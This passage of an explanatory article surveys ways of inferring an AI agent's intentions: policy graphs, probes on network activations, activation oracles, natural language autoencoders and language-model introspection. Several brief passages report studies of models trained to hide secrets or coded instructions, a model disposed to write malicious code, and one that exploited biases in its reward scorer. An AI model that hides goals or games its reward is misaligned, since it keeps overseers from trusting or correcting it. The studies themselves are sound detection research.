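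The rule can return several desires at once, and they may be related in different ways. Suppose an Overcooked agent holding an onion has a value of 0.9 for putting it in the pot and 0.6 for serving soup later. These are stages of the same project, so the answer could be "put this onion in the pot, and then probably serve soup". The values don't have to add up to 1, because the agent can do both. Without more information, we can only conclude that the chance of both is at least 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5. We can't just multiply the values, because success at the first stage may make the second more likely.

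Rival goals need different wording. Suppose a car at a junction has a value of 0.45 for turning left and 0.45 for turning right. At C = 0.5, no intention can be named under the rule, although the car will almost certainly turn. The asker can fix this by adding a desire that covers both actions. The answer then becomes "turn, but it isn't clear which way".

The answer should include the probability, because "deliver" alone sounds equally certain at 0.51 and 0.99. A phrase such as "about nine times in ten" may be easier to understand than 0.895. "The robot will probably deliver" is also safer than "I want to deliver", which sounds like the robot reporting on itself, when the answer comes from a model that someone else built from the robot's logs.

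The answer "no intention can be named" also needs careful wording, because people may take it to mean "the agent has no goal". A better answer for the empty-handed robot at C = 0.8 is "none of the listed goals is likely enough to name; the most likely is delivery, at about 0.5". If the current state never appeared in the logs, the system has no value to compare with C and should report that instead.

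### A published answer: State 11

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give a complete set of answers for one state in the Simple kitchen. The agent is the one trained to play with an imitation of a human partner. The researchers chose a fairly common state at random from those with an intention to report, and it turned out to be State 11. The agent is holding a dish and facing a pot of finished soup, with its partner to the southwest. At C = 0.5, the answers are:

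| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do you intend to do? | Serve soup (0.505) |
| Why would you interact? | It raises the value for serving soup by 0.08 |
| How do you plan to serve soup? | Interact (0.82), right (0.89), down (1.0), interact |

The numbers in the last row are the intention values after each action. The first "interact" scoops the soup and the second delivers it. The plan also lists how the described state should change. For example, the pot is empty after the first action and has started to fill again after the third. The partner must be filling it, because the agent's hands are full.

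The "what" answer exceeds the threshold by only 0.005, so there would have been no answer at C = 0.51. Even a simple proportion counted from 1,000 independent visits would have a standard error of 0.016, about three times that margin. A fair wording would be "It may well serve soup, but it's about even."

Interacting in State 11 raises the value by 0.08 on average, from 0.505 to about 0.585. The plan shows a rise to 0.82 because it uses the best recorded result of interacting instead of the average. The logs contain only two other actions in State 11, up and down. Since the state's value is an average over all three actions, up and down must lead on average to values below 0.505.

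The researchers attribute the other 0.495 to times when the agent gives up and leaves the serving to its partner. But by their definition, an agent that abandons this soup and serves another one later has still fulfilled the desire. This agent does most of the serving in a pair that averages 251 points per episode, so its chance of serving again at some point should be well above one half. Perhaps the cut-off discards the many improbable paths to later soups, as it does in the hall of pillars. In that case, 0.505 is closer to the chance of serving *this* soup, which is what the asker wants to know, but the figure would change with ε. A stated step limit would make it easier to interpret.

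### Answering "how?"

The plan in State 11 comes from the simpler of two algorithms. From the current state, this algorithm picks the action and next state with the highest intention value among those in the logs. It repeats this until the agent reaches a state in S_d, then adds the fulfilling action.

For an empty-handed robot whose shift ends when it charges, the possible next states have values of 0.895 (corridor with a parcel), 0.767 (still empty-handed) and 0 (charging). The algorithm picks the corridor, then the door, so the plan is "pick up a parcel, go to the door, drop it".

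This plan is optimistic. The values beside its steps give the chance of delivering by any route, but the robot follows these exact three steps with a probability of only 0.513. The algorithm also accepts any step that happened at least once, however unlikely it is. Suppose the logs show that someone once put a parcel on the waiting robot's tray and pushed the robot to the door. The door has a higher value than the corridor, so the plan would become "wait, then drop the parcel". Requiring a minimum probability for each step would prevent this.

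The algorithm can also loop. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note in their preprint that, because a state's value is an average over what follows, some next state always has a value at least as high. That value may be equal, though, and moving to a state of equal value may not bring the agent closer to its goal. For the robot that returns after charging, every exact value is 1, so from the empty-handed state the algorithm could choose "wait" every time and never finish. The published steps contain no check for repeated states. If there is a step limit, the asker can avoid the problem by reducing the limit by one after each action, so that the plan has to finish in time. For example, from the empty-handed state with three steps left, the corridor is worth 0.855 with two steps left, while waiting and charging are worth 0.

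The second algorithm samples possible futures by drawing an action and next state at each step from the recorded probabilities. A run succeeds if it reaches a state in S_d and fails if the intention value falls below C. For the empty-handed robot at C = 0.5, again with charging as the end of the shift, about 77 in 100 runs reach the door and 23 end at the charger. The asker sees how the robot might fail as well as succeed. The success rate slightly overstates the chance of delivery, since a robot at the door doesn't always drop its parcel.

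### Answering "why this action?"

An action has a purpose, in this method, if it makes a reported intention more likely to succeed. The test is the expected rise in the intention value:

rise = Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) I_d(s') − I_d(s).

If the system can't name an intention in the current state, it treats the action as unintentional and gives no reason. For the robot whose shift ends when it charges, the rises are:

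| Described state | Action | Value before | Value after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed (E) | Picks up a parcel | 0.767 | 0.895 | +0.128 |
| | Waits | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0 |
| | Leaves to charge | 0.767 | 0 | −0.767 |
| Parcel in corridor (P) | Goes to the door | 0.895 | 0.995 | +0.099 |
| | Leaves to charge | 0.895 | 0 | −0.895 |
| Parcel at door (Q) | Drops it | 0.995 | 1 | +0.005 |
| | Steps back | 0.995 | 0.895 | −0.099 |

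At C = 0.5, the answer to "why did you pick up the parcel?" is therefore "to deliver it; picking it up raised the chance of delivery from 0.77 to 0.90". Delivery can't explain why the robot left to charge.

The printed formula needs an exception for dropping the parcel. This action fulfils the desire but leaves the robot empty-handed, a state worth 0.767, so the formula gives a fall of 0.228. Counting fulfilment as 1 corrects this.

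A deeper problem is that the formula compares an action with the agent's own habits. Outside S_d, a state's value is the average of the values that follow its actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one, so the average change in value is 0. A better robot might always pick up a parcel, go to the door and drop it. Every state would then have a value of 1 and no action could raise it, so the test would detect no purpose in the robot's actions, although this robot is more committed than the original.

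A perfectly consistent robot's logs contain no alternative actions, so the natural fix of comparing the action with another isn't available. To answer "why not that other action?", the preprint suggests asking "why would you take it?" about each action and comparing the answers. This also doesn't work if the agent rarely or never took the other action.

Some actions lower the expected value but might still turn out well. The preprint's example is entering a lottery, which makes sense as an attempt to get money even though the chance of winning is low. For such gambles, the method reports the probability that the value won't fall and how much the agent could gain.

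*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* contains an example from real driving data, again with C = 0.5. A car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in without signalling. Three seconds earlier, the car intended to keep its lane, with a value of 0.993. The answer now is that it intends to change lanes to the right, with a value of 0.589, and plans to accelerate and turn right, which has a 0.2 probability of raising that value by 0.411.

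The car brakes instead. When asked why, the system answers that braking helps bring about a lane change to the *left*, because it has a 0.2 probability of raising that value by 0.008.

A possible gain of 0.008 is too small to accept as a reason for braking. The researchers suggest that the car was probably serving a goal they hadn't listed, such as avoiding an obstacle. If the system required a minimum gain before naming a purpose, it could have answered that none of the listed goals explains why the car braked.

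## Decoding the goal from a neural network's activations

Anyone who can read the activations of an agent's neural network can look for the agent's goal in them, but the activations are unlabeled. The network that steers the delivery robot might compute thousands of numbers before each move without any single one standing for "deliver". Researchers therefore train a probe to learn which patterns of activations go with which goal.

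### Training and testing a probe

For the robot, the work takes four steps:

1. Record the activations over many trips and label each moment with what the robot did later. If it delivered a parcel before it next recharged, the label is "deliver", and otherwise it is "recharge".
2. Train the probe to predict the label from the activations on some of the trips, and test it on the rest.
3. Train a second probe of the same kind on the network's input alone, such as the camera image and the battery level, and compare the two.
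4. Change the activations so that the probe's answer switches from "deliver" to "recharge", and see whether the robot turns round.

Nobody can observe the goal itself, so the labels have to come from later behaviour, and some of them will be wrong. If someone cancels an order when the robot is halfway to the door, and the robot goes off to recharge, every earlier moment of the trip is labelled "recharge" even though the robot was on its way to deliver. Such trips are worth setting aside to test the probe. If it outputs "deliver" right up to the cancellation, it is probably tracking what the robot intends. A probe that outputs "recharge" from the start has picked up some other clue to how the trip will end, such as the time of day at which people tend to cancel.

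Accuracy can look high for a useless probe. If 90 of 100 moments have the label "deliver", a probe that always answers "deliver" is right 90% of the time. Researchers often use the *macro F1* score instead. For each label, they compute

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the probe's answers with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. They then average over the labels. The useless probe gets 0.95 for "deliver" and 0 for "recharge", so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

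The second probe, which predicts from the network's input instead of its activations, guards against mistaking information in the input for a goal. Suppose the robot recharges whenever its battery falls below 20%. The battery level predicts recharging, and the activations probably contain the battery level because it is part of the input. A probe on the activations could then score well even if the network represents no goal. If the activations give much better predictions than the input does, the network has already computed part of the decision. This comparison is only informative if both probes are simple. The network computes its activations from its input, so a powerful enough probe could repeat that computation and predict just as well from the input alone.

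The usual decoder is a linear probe, which has one list of weights for each goal. For each goal, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, then picks the goal with the highest total. For example, suppose a toy network has two activations, currently 2 and 1, and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "deliver" and (0, 1) for "recharge". The totals are 2 and 1, so the probe picks "deliver", with a probability of 0.73 after a softmax. Adding the "recharge" weights to the activations twice changes them to 2 and 3, and the probe then picks "recharge" with the same probability.

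The probe's output was bound to switch because the edit used the probe's own weights, so only the robot's behaviour counts as evidence. If the robot still goes to the door, the network contained information that predicted the goal but didn't use it, at least not in that place or form. This can happen even when the probe is highly accurate.

### From finding the cheese to finding the plan

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of goals inside a trained agent, looked for the position of a target. The agent was a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between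 the two. From three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, they could predict the choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards the corresponding spot in the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

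These channels show where the cheese is, but the agent sometimes ignored the cheese or the edited spot. So decoding a target's position from a network's activations doesn't establish that the agent intends to go there. Later work on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, came closer to identifying intentions by decoding what the agent was going to do.

### Decoding and redirecting a Sokoban plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. A careless push can make a level impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no simulator for trying out moves. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the board.

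The researchers tried to decode two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto it again, and if so from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off it, and if so in which direction.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could fill in the correct value only after the agent had finished the level. They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for the square in question, so they had 160 weights and little capacity to compute a plan themselves.

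These probes had a far higher macro F1 than probes that saw the board instead of the activations. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square in that square's activations. The comparison with the board probes slightly favours the activations, though, because the activations for one square can reflect the whole board. The board probes saw only one square or a 3 × 3 patch, which is rarely enough to tell where a box will end up.

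The researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, and these usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. An asker could follow the arrows to an answer such as "It intends to push the left-hand box to the top target." The researchers also held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 more runs before the first move. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better over these runs. During training, the probes' scores rose along with the number of extra levels the agent could solve when given time to think first.

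To find out whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction the long route took. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the agent could take either route itself and 200 where it could push a box along either route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained, random probes.

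| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points across random probes. An edit that redirects the agent a third of the time may therefore only be disturbing it. Edits using the trained probes redirected the agent much more often, especially in the third layer, so I think this is strong evidence that the agent acts on the decoded plan.

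The Sokoban network was also a favourable case because its activations have the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look, and they could guess from the rules of the game which facts to look for. They found evidence of planning in a second kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but did not settle whether a generic agent in a generic environment can learn to plan.

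### A language model in a grid world

A language model has no such convenient layout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals and plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, reasoned in writing and chose a direction, one move at a time, until it reached a goal square.

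Someone watching only the agent's behaviour could easily conclude that it wanted a key, although its task was to reach the goal square. In grids that contained a key but no door to open with it, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

For the probes, the researchers used grids without keys, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. They took activations just before the model began to reason and again just before it gave its move. From the earlier activations, a probe with one hidden layer predicted the contents of each square with about 70% accuracy, reaching 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe reached 39.1% on the same grids. The decoded maps were blurry, with several squares near the goal labelled "goal", but the best guesses for the positions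 of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. Walls were decoded less clearly than the agent and the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average across grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% were optimal on the real grid. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's mistakes came from a poor picture of its surroundings rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

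The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, though it may be true. In an open grid, two of the four directions often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move will fairly often match an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded map also predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid. It did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but a more lenient test was bound to raise the score.

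A second decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plan by continuing its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activations from before reasoning were better for predicting longer stretches, giving the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because an agent crossing a grid often repeats its last move. Still, the map also became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Activations from before reasoning may therefore be the better guide to where such an agent is heading, though its next move is easier to predict afterwards.

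Interventions were much less effective than in Sokoban. When the researchers edited one layer at the positions the probes had used, the agent's choice of move didn't change. It changed only when they edited every layer together, either where the model processed the grid or immediately before it named its move. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that editing highly decodable information gave little control over the action. The probes show that the model has a rough map and some information about its route, but they don't show that it uses this information to choose its moves.

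### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can only choose among the labels in its training data, so it shares the policy graph's problem with goals that nobody listed. A newer approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to examine. The user writes a question such as "What is this model trying to do?" and puts placeholders in front of it. At each placeholder, the system adds one of the examined model's activation vectors, v, to the oracle's own activations, h, after scaling it to the same length:

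h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It learned to do this from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and exercises where it guessed the words before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that had learned to keep secrets. Some had learned to make the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. Another model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle was right 59% of the time on this task, compared with 52% for the earlier method. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that didn't look inside the model did better than the oracle. The best method of this kind had the model complete a sentence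 such as "The secret is...".

The oracle may invent a plausible answer. It is a capable language model that was not trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made things up when the researchers pressed for specifics.

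The same paper describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. Suppose an agent is instructed to book a cheap flight, and the oracle answers, "It wants to book a flight." The oracle may have recovered only the instructions. It would then give the same answer even if the agent had abandoned the flight for something else, which is the change the asker most needs to know about.

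Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. For better training questions, they had another language model split the examined model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They say it still hallucinates frequently, and that in many settings people could learn as much by reading the model's reasoning.

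The researchers also found two ways to get better results from an oracle. The first is to repeat the question and accept an answer only if most of the repeats agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten had to agree, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of the questions got an accepted answer. This requirement works much like the commitment threshold in a policy graph, but it can't filter out a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

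The second applies to yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the agent trying to deliver?" Some oracles say "no" to almost everything. On one task, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but it leaned more strongly towards "yes" for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time. Someone with a list of candidate goals could therefore ask the same question about each goal and compare how strongly the oracle leans towards "yes" instead of comparing its answers.

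Natural language autoencoders add a check on the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the activations mean. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

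In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the line break mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

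These descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The training seems to allow such errors, since a wrong king from the right dynasty may help the reconstruction almost as much as the right one. For an agent's goal, the theme may be enough to tell "delivering" from "recharging", but if the goal is "deliver parcel 12", the description could easily get the parcel number wrong.

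### Which goals a model can put into words

Some of what goes on in a language model may be beyond its power to report. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part that a model can talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the words that the model produces, either immediately or later. They average this effect over a thousand texts into a matrix J for each layer. The lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score for an activation h:

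lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into word scores, norm rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts picks out ideas that the model is generally ready to express, whether or not it is about to express them now.

At any moment, only a few of these word patterns are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the network's activity that these patterns make up. Most of the model's processing takes place outside it. Anthropic summarises experiments in which the researchers blocked the model's J-space. The model still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

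A goal represented in the J-space is therefore one the model could state, though it might not. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In another model, which had learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers during training, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". Habits outside the J-space could affect what an agent does even though the agent can't report them. GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to go toward useless keys might be one of these habits, but Arghal and colleagues didn't test for it.

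In its basic form, the lens gives only single words or pieces of words, which limits its use for naming goals. It might show "deliver" but can't show "deliver this parcel before recharging". If "trick" appears, that is a good reason to investigate the agent, but the investigator still won't know from that word whom the agent means to trick or why.

### What decoding adds, and what it costs

Decoding can reveal a goal before any action shows it. The Sokoban plan was readable while the agent was standing still, and the rhyme was readable a full line before it appeared. A good probe might also distinguish delivering from recharging while the robot is in a corridor that both routes share. The probe's answers still have to be tested against what the agent does next.

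The asker needs to record the network's activations, and to change them for the intervention test, which people who use a commercial model over the internet usually can't do. Decoding also needs training data. Bush and colleagues needed 3,000 complete episodes to train their probes, and Arghal and colleagues trained their plan decoder on 3,000 runs. An activation oracle needs about a million examples but fairly little computing time, at 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on a faster one for a model with 70 billion.

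Rare goals are the hardest to label. If the robot visits the repair bench once in a thousand trips, 3,000 trips will contain about three examples, far too few to train and test a probe. The asker also has to repeat the tests whenever the developers retrain the network, because the pattern that meant "deliver" in the old version may mean something else in the new one.

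## Asking a language-model agent in words

An agent that runs on a large language model can answer "what do you want to do now?" in a sentence. The asker doesn't need logs, a planner, access to activations or a prepared list of candidate goals. But a fluent answer may be false, so the asker has to know what the answer depends on, and that varies with how the question is asked.

### Three ways to ask

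Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot. Before each command, it receives a record of the job so far, reasons in writing and then outputs something like "go to the lift". To find out what the robot intends at step 40, an asker can do one of three things:

1. Copy the conversation up to step 40, add the question to the copy, read the answer and delete the copy. The answer is the model's description of itself. It comes from a separate run of the model, not from the run that produces the robot's next command.
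2. Read what the model writes before it outputs command 40. This gives the considerations that the model put into words on the way to the command, if the company that runs the model makes them visible.
3. Cut off the reasoning partway, add a line such as "The next command is", and record how probable each command is as a continuation. This gives the command the robot would issue if it had to act at once, and the model doesn't have to describe itself at all.

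A model's answer can disagree with the agent's action. Okcu and colleagues asked a model about situations it had faced while crossing a grid. In three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. Because the answer comes from a separate run, it can contain a fact that played no part in the original choice. Likewise, a model given a copy of the robot's conversation might answer "deliver parcel 12" because the order is in its input, while the robot is heading for the charger.

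A single answer can also be a fluke. In 33 situations linked to the agent's failures, the researchers asked the model whether the key was next to the agent in a given direction. When the model always picked its most probable next word, it was right 67.4% of the time. The most common of ten randomly sampled answers was right 97.0% of the time. An asker can therefore question ten copies and take the most common answer, while also noting whether they name several different goals.

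### Why the question should go to a copy

Typing the question into the running conversation would be simpler, but the question and answer would stay there, and every later command would depend on them.

Okcu and colleagues stopped the agent's reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence claiming that the second most probable move was correct. Their main analysis covers the 201 cases in which the agent eventually made a different move. The suggested move became the most probable every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the eventual move had a probability of 0.95 or more. A sentence in favour of the most probable move raised its average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. A sentence that named no move changed which move was most probable in 9.6% of cases.

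Suppose the robot is undecided between delivering and recharging, and someone asks, "Are you taking that to the door?" If the model writes "yes", that answer may work like the supporting sentence and lead the robot to go to the door. The answer then looks accurate, although the robot might have gone to the charger if nobody had asked. The researchers inserted their sentences into the model's reasoning and didn't test questions from a user, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

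Forced-choice questions should also go to a copy of the agent, since they add text to its context. The copy needs the same input as the running agent, including tool results and hidden instructions, because different input may well produce a different answer.

### When the agent settles on its next move

Okcu and colleagues used forced choices to follow decisions as they formed. Their agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, the same model Arghal and colleagues had searched for maps and plans. On a 9 × 9 grid, the agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal square. At each step, the model received the whole grid and a note on whether the agent held the key, but no record of earlier moves. It then reasoned, typically for about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and chose left, right, up or down.

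For 1,276 decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning at up to 80 points and recorded the probabilities of the four moves at each cut. The move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. At the last cut, the forced choice matched the actual move every time.

A preference settles at the point after which the leading move never changes. If the leading moves at five cuts are up, left, up, up and up, the preference settles at the third. The median decision settled 0.49 of the way through the reasoning, and the leading move changed six times on average before settling. An asker can identify this point only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the lead would change again.

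In 753 of the decisions, the researchers could also find a written commitment, which they define strictly as a concluding sentence that names the eventual move, with no later sentence naming a different one. The preference settled before that sentence in all but one of these cases (99.87%), with a median lead of 523 tokens. Such a sentence tends to come late, so the lead doesn't show that the model decides first and then writes a justification. Only 37.0% of all decisions settled before the first mention of any candidate move in the reasoning. Someone reading along would usually have seen at least one candidate by the time the preference settled, but couldn't have told which move would win.

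The reasoning also strongly influenced the choice. The researchers took the prompt from one decision and attached reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the move that matched the borrowed reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they attached, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the original prompt. Attaching just the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this effect. Most of the reasoning before the choice settles describes the grid, so the model may have relied on a written description of the wrong situation instead of the correct grid in its input. Telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning changed its choice to the intended move in only 1.0% of cases.

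Editing activations was much less effective. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens before the forced choice, where the activations predicted how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that other edits might work better.

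The timing result shows that the text states the move late, and the transplant result shows that the text largely controls the move. Both can be true if the early text, which describes the situation and compares options, determines the choice before any sentence states it.

### The gap between belief and action

The "gap" in the study's title is the value an agent loses by not acting on what it appears to know. Okcu and colleagues estimate it from a belief and a value. The belief, q(s), is the probability that probes on the activations assign to each possible state s. The value, g(s), is how strongly the agent's past choices suggest that it prefers to be in state s. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the gap is

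R = max_a' Σ_s q(s) g(T(s, a')) − Σ_s q(s) g(T(s, a)).

The first term is the expected value of the best available move, and the second is the expected value of the move the agent made. In an invented example from the paper, the agent goes right, which is worth 2.47 averaged over the places it might be. Going up would have been worth 3.95, so the gap is 1.48.

In the actual runs, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. Its moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs even though those beliefs became less precise. The values behind these figures are rough. In situations not used for fitting, the value model predicted only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% by chance. The drop in the gap is suggestive, but a better value model could change its size.

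Asking the agent about its surroundings also gave little warning that its leading move would change. The leading move changed 682 times in the decisions where the researchers also collected answers about nearby walls, the key and the door. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong at the same moment in only 14 of these changes (2.1%).

All these results concern the next move, but "what do you want to do now?" is usually about a goal beyond it. "Up" could be a step towards the key or towards the door. Two routes to the key may be equally short, so the leading move could keep changing while the goal stays the same. An asker could make the agent choose between "fetch the key" and "go to the door", but the agent never has to output those phrases to act, so its answer would be another, shorter self-description.

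### Whether a model can report what it meant

A self-description is more useful if it depends on what the network computed. In this research, *introspection* means reporting an internal state based on the state itself rather than guessing it from the visible text. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first appeared in 2025) tests this for a very small intention, that of saying a word.

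Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually answered that it was an accident. In other trials, he added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often. Adding a pattern for some other word had less effect, and adding the "bread" pattern later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

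The answer therefore depended partly on what the network had computed before the word appeared, as a report of an intention should. The explanation was less trustworthy, because when Opus 4.1 accepted the planted word, it also made up a reason the word had come to mind. So an agent might correctly report what it was going to do but be wrong about why.

This evidence is encouraging, but Lindsey stresses that introspection still usually fails. In a related test, he told the models he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Even with the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. The encouraging evidence also concerns a word the model has just output, which is much simpler than a goal that will take thirty steps to reach.

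Later work shows that the answers depend heavily on the model and the wording. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. An agent that notices something happening inside it but can't identify it can't answer a question about its goal.

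In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models detect injections as such. They added trials that left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced the original detection result, often classified these trials as injections too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when they were given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only register that something is unusual. Their criticism applies less directly to the "bread" experiment, because a general sense that something was odd wouldn't explain why the matching word's pattern had more effect than another word's.

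An agent may describe an intention based on words it never chose, which matters if its record contains text from another model or an attacker. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted opinions into models' replies that went against the models' usual ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of these opinions, depending on how they were inserted, and never disowned its own words. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) put Lindsey's question to ten open-weight models, which claimed on average 25.3% of the replies that the researchers had forced on them.

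### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

In an older test, as Lindsey describes it, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model to predict the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Binder and colleagues took this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider with the same data lacks. Song and colleagues objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

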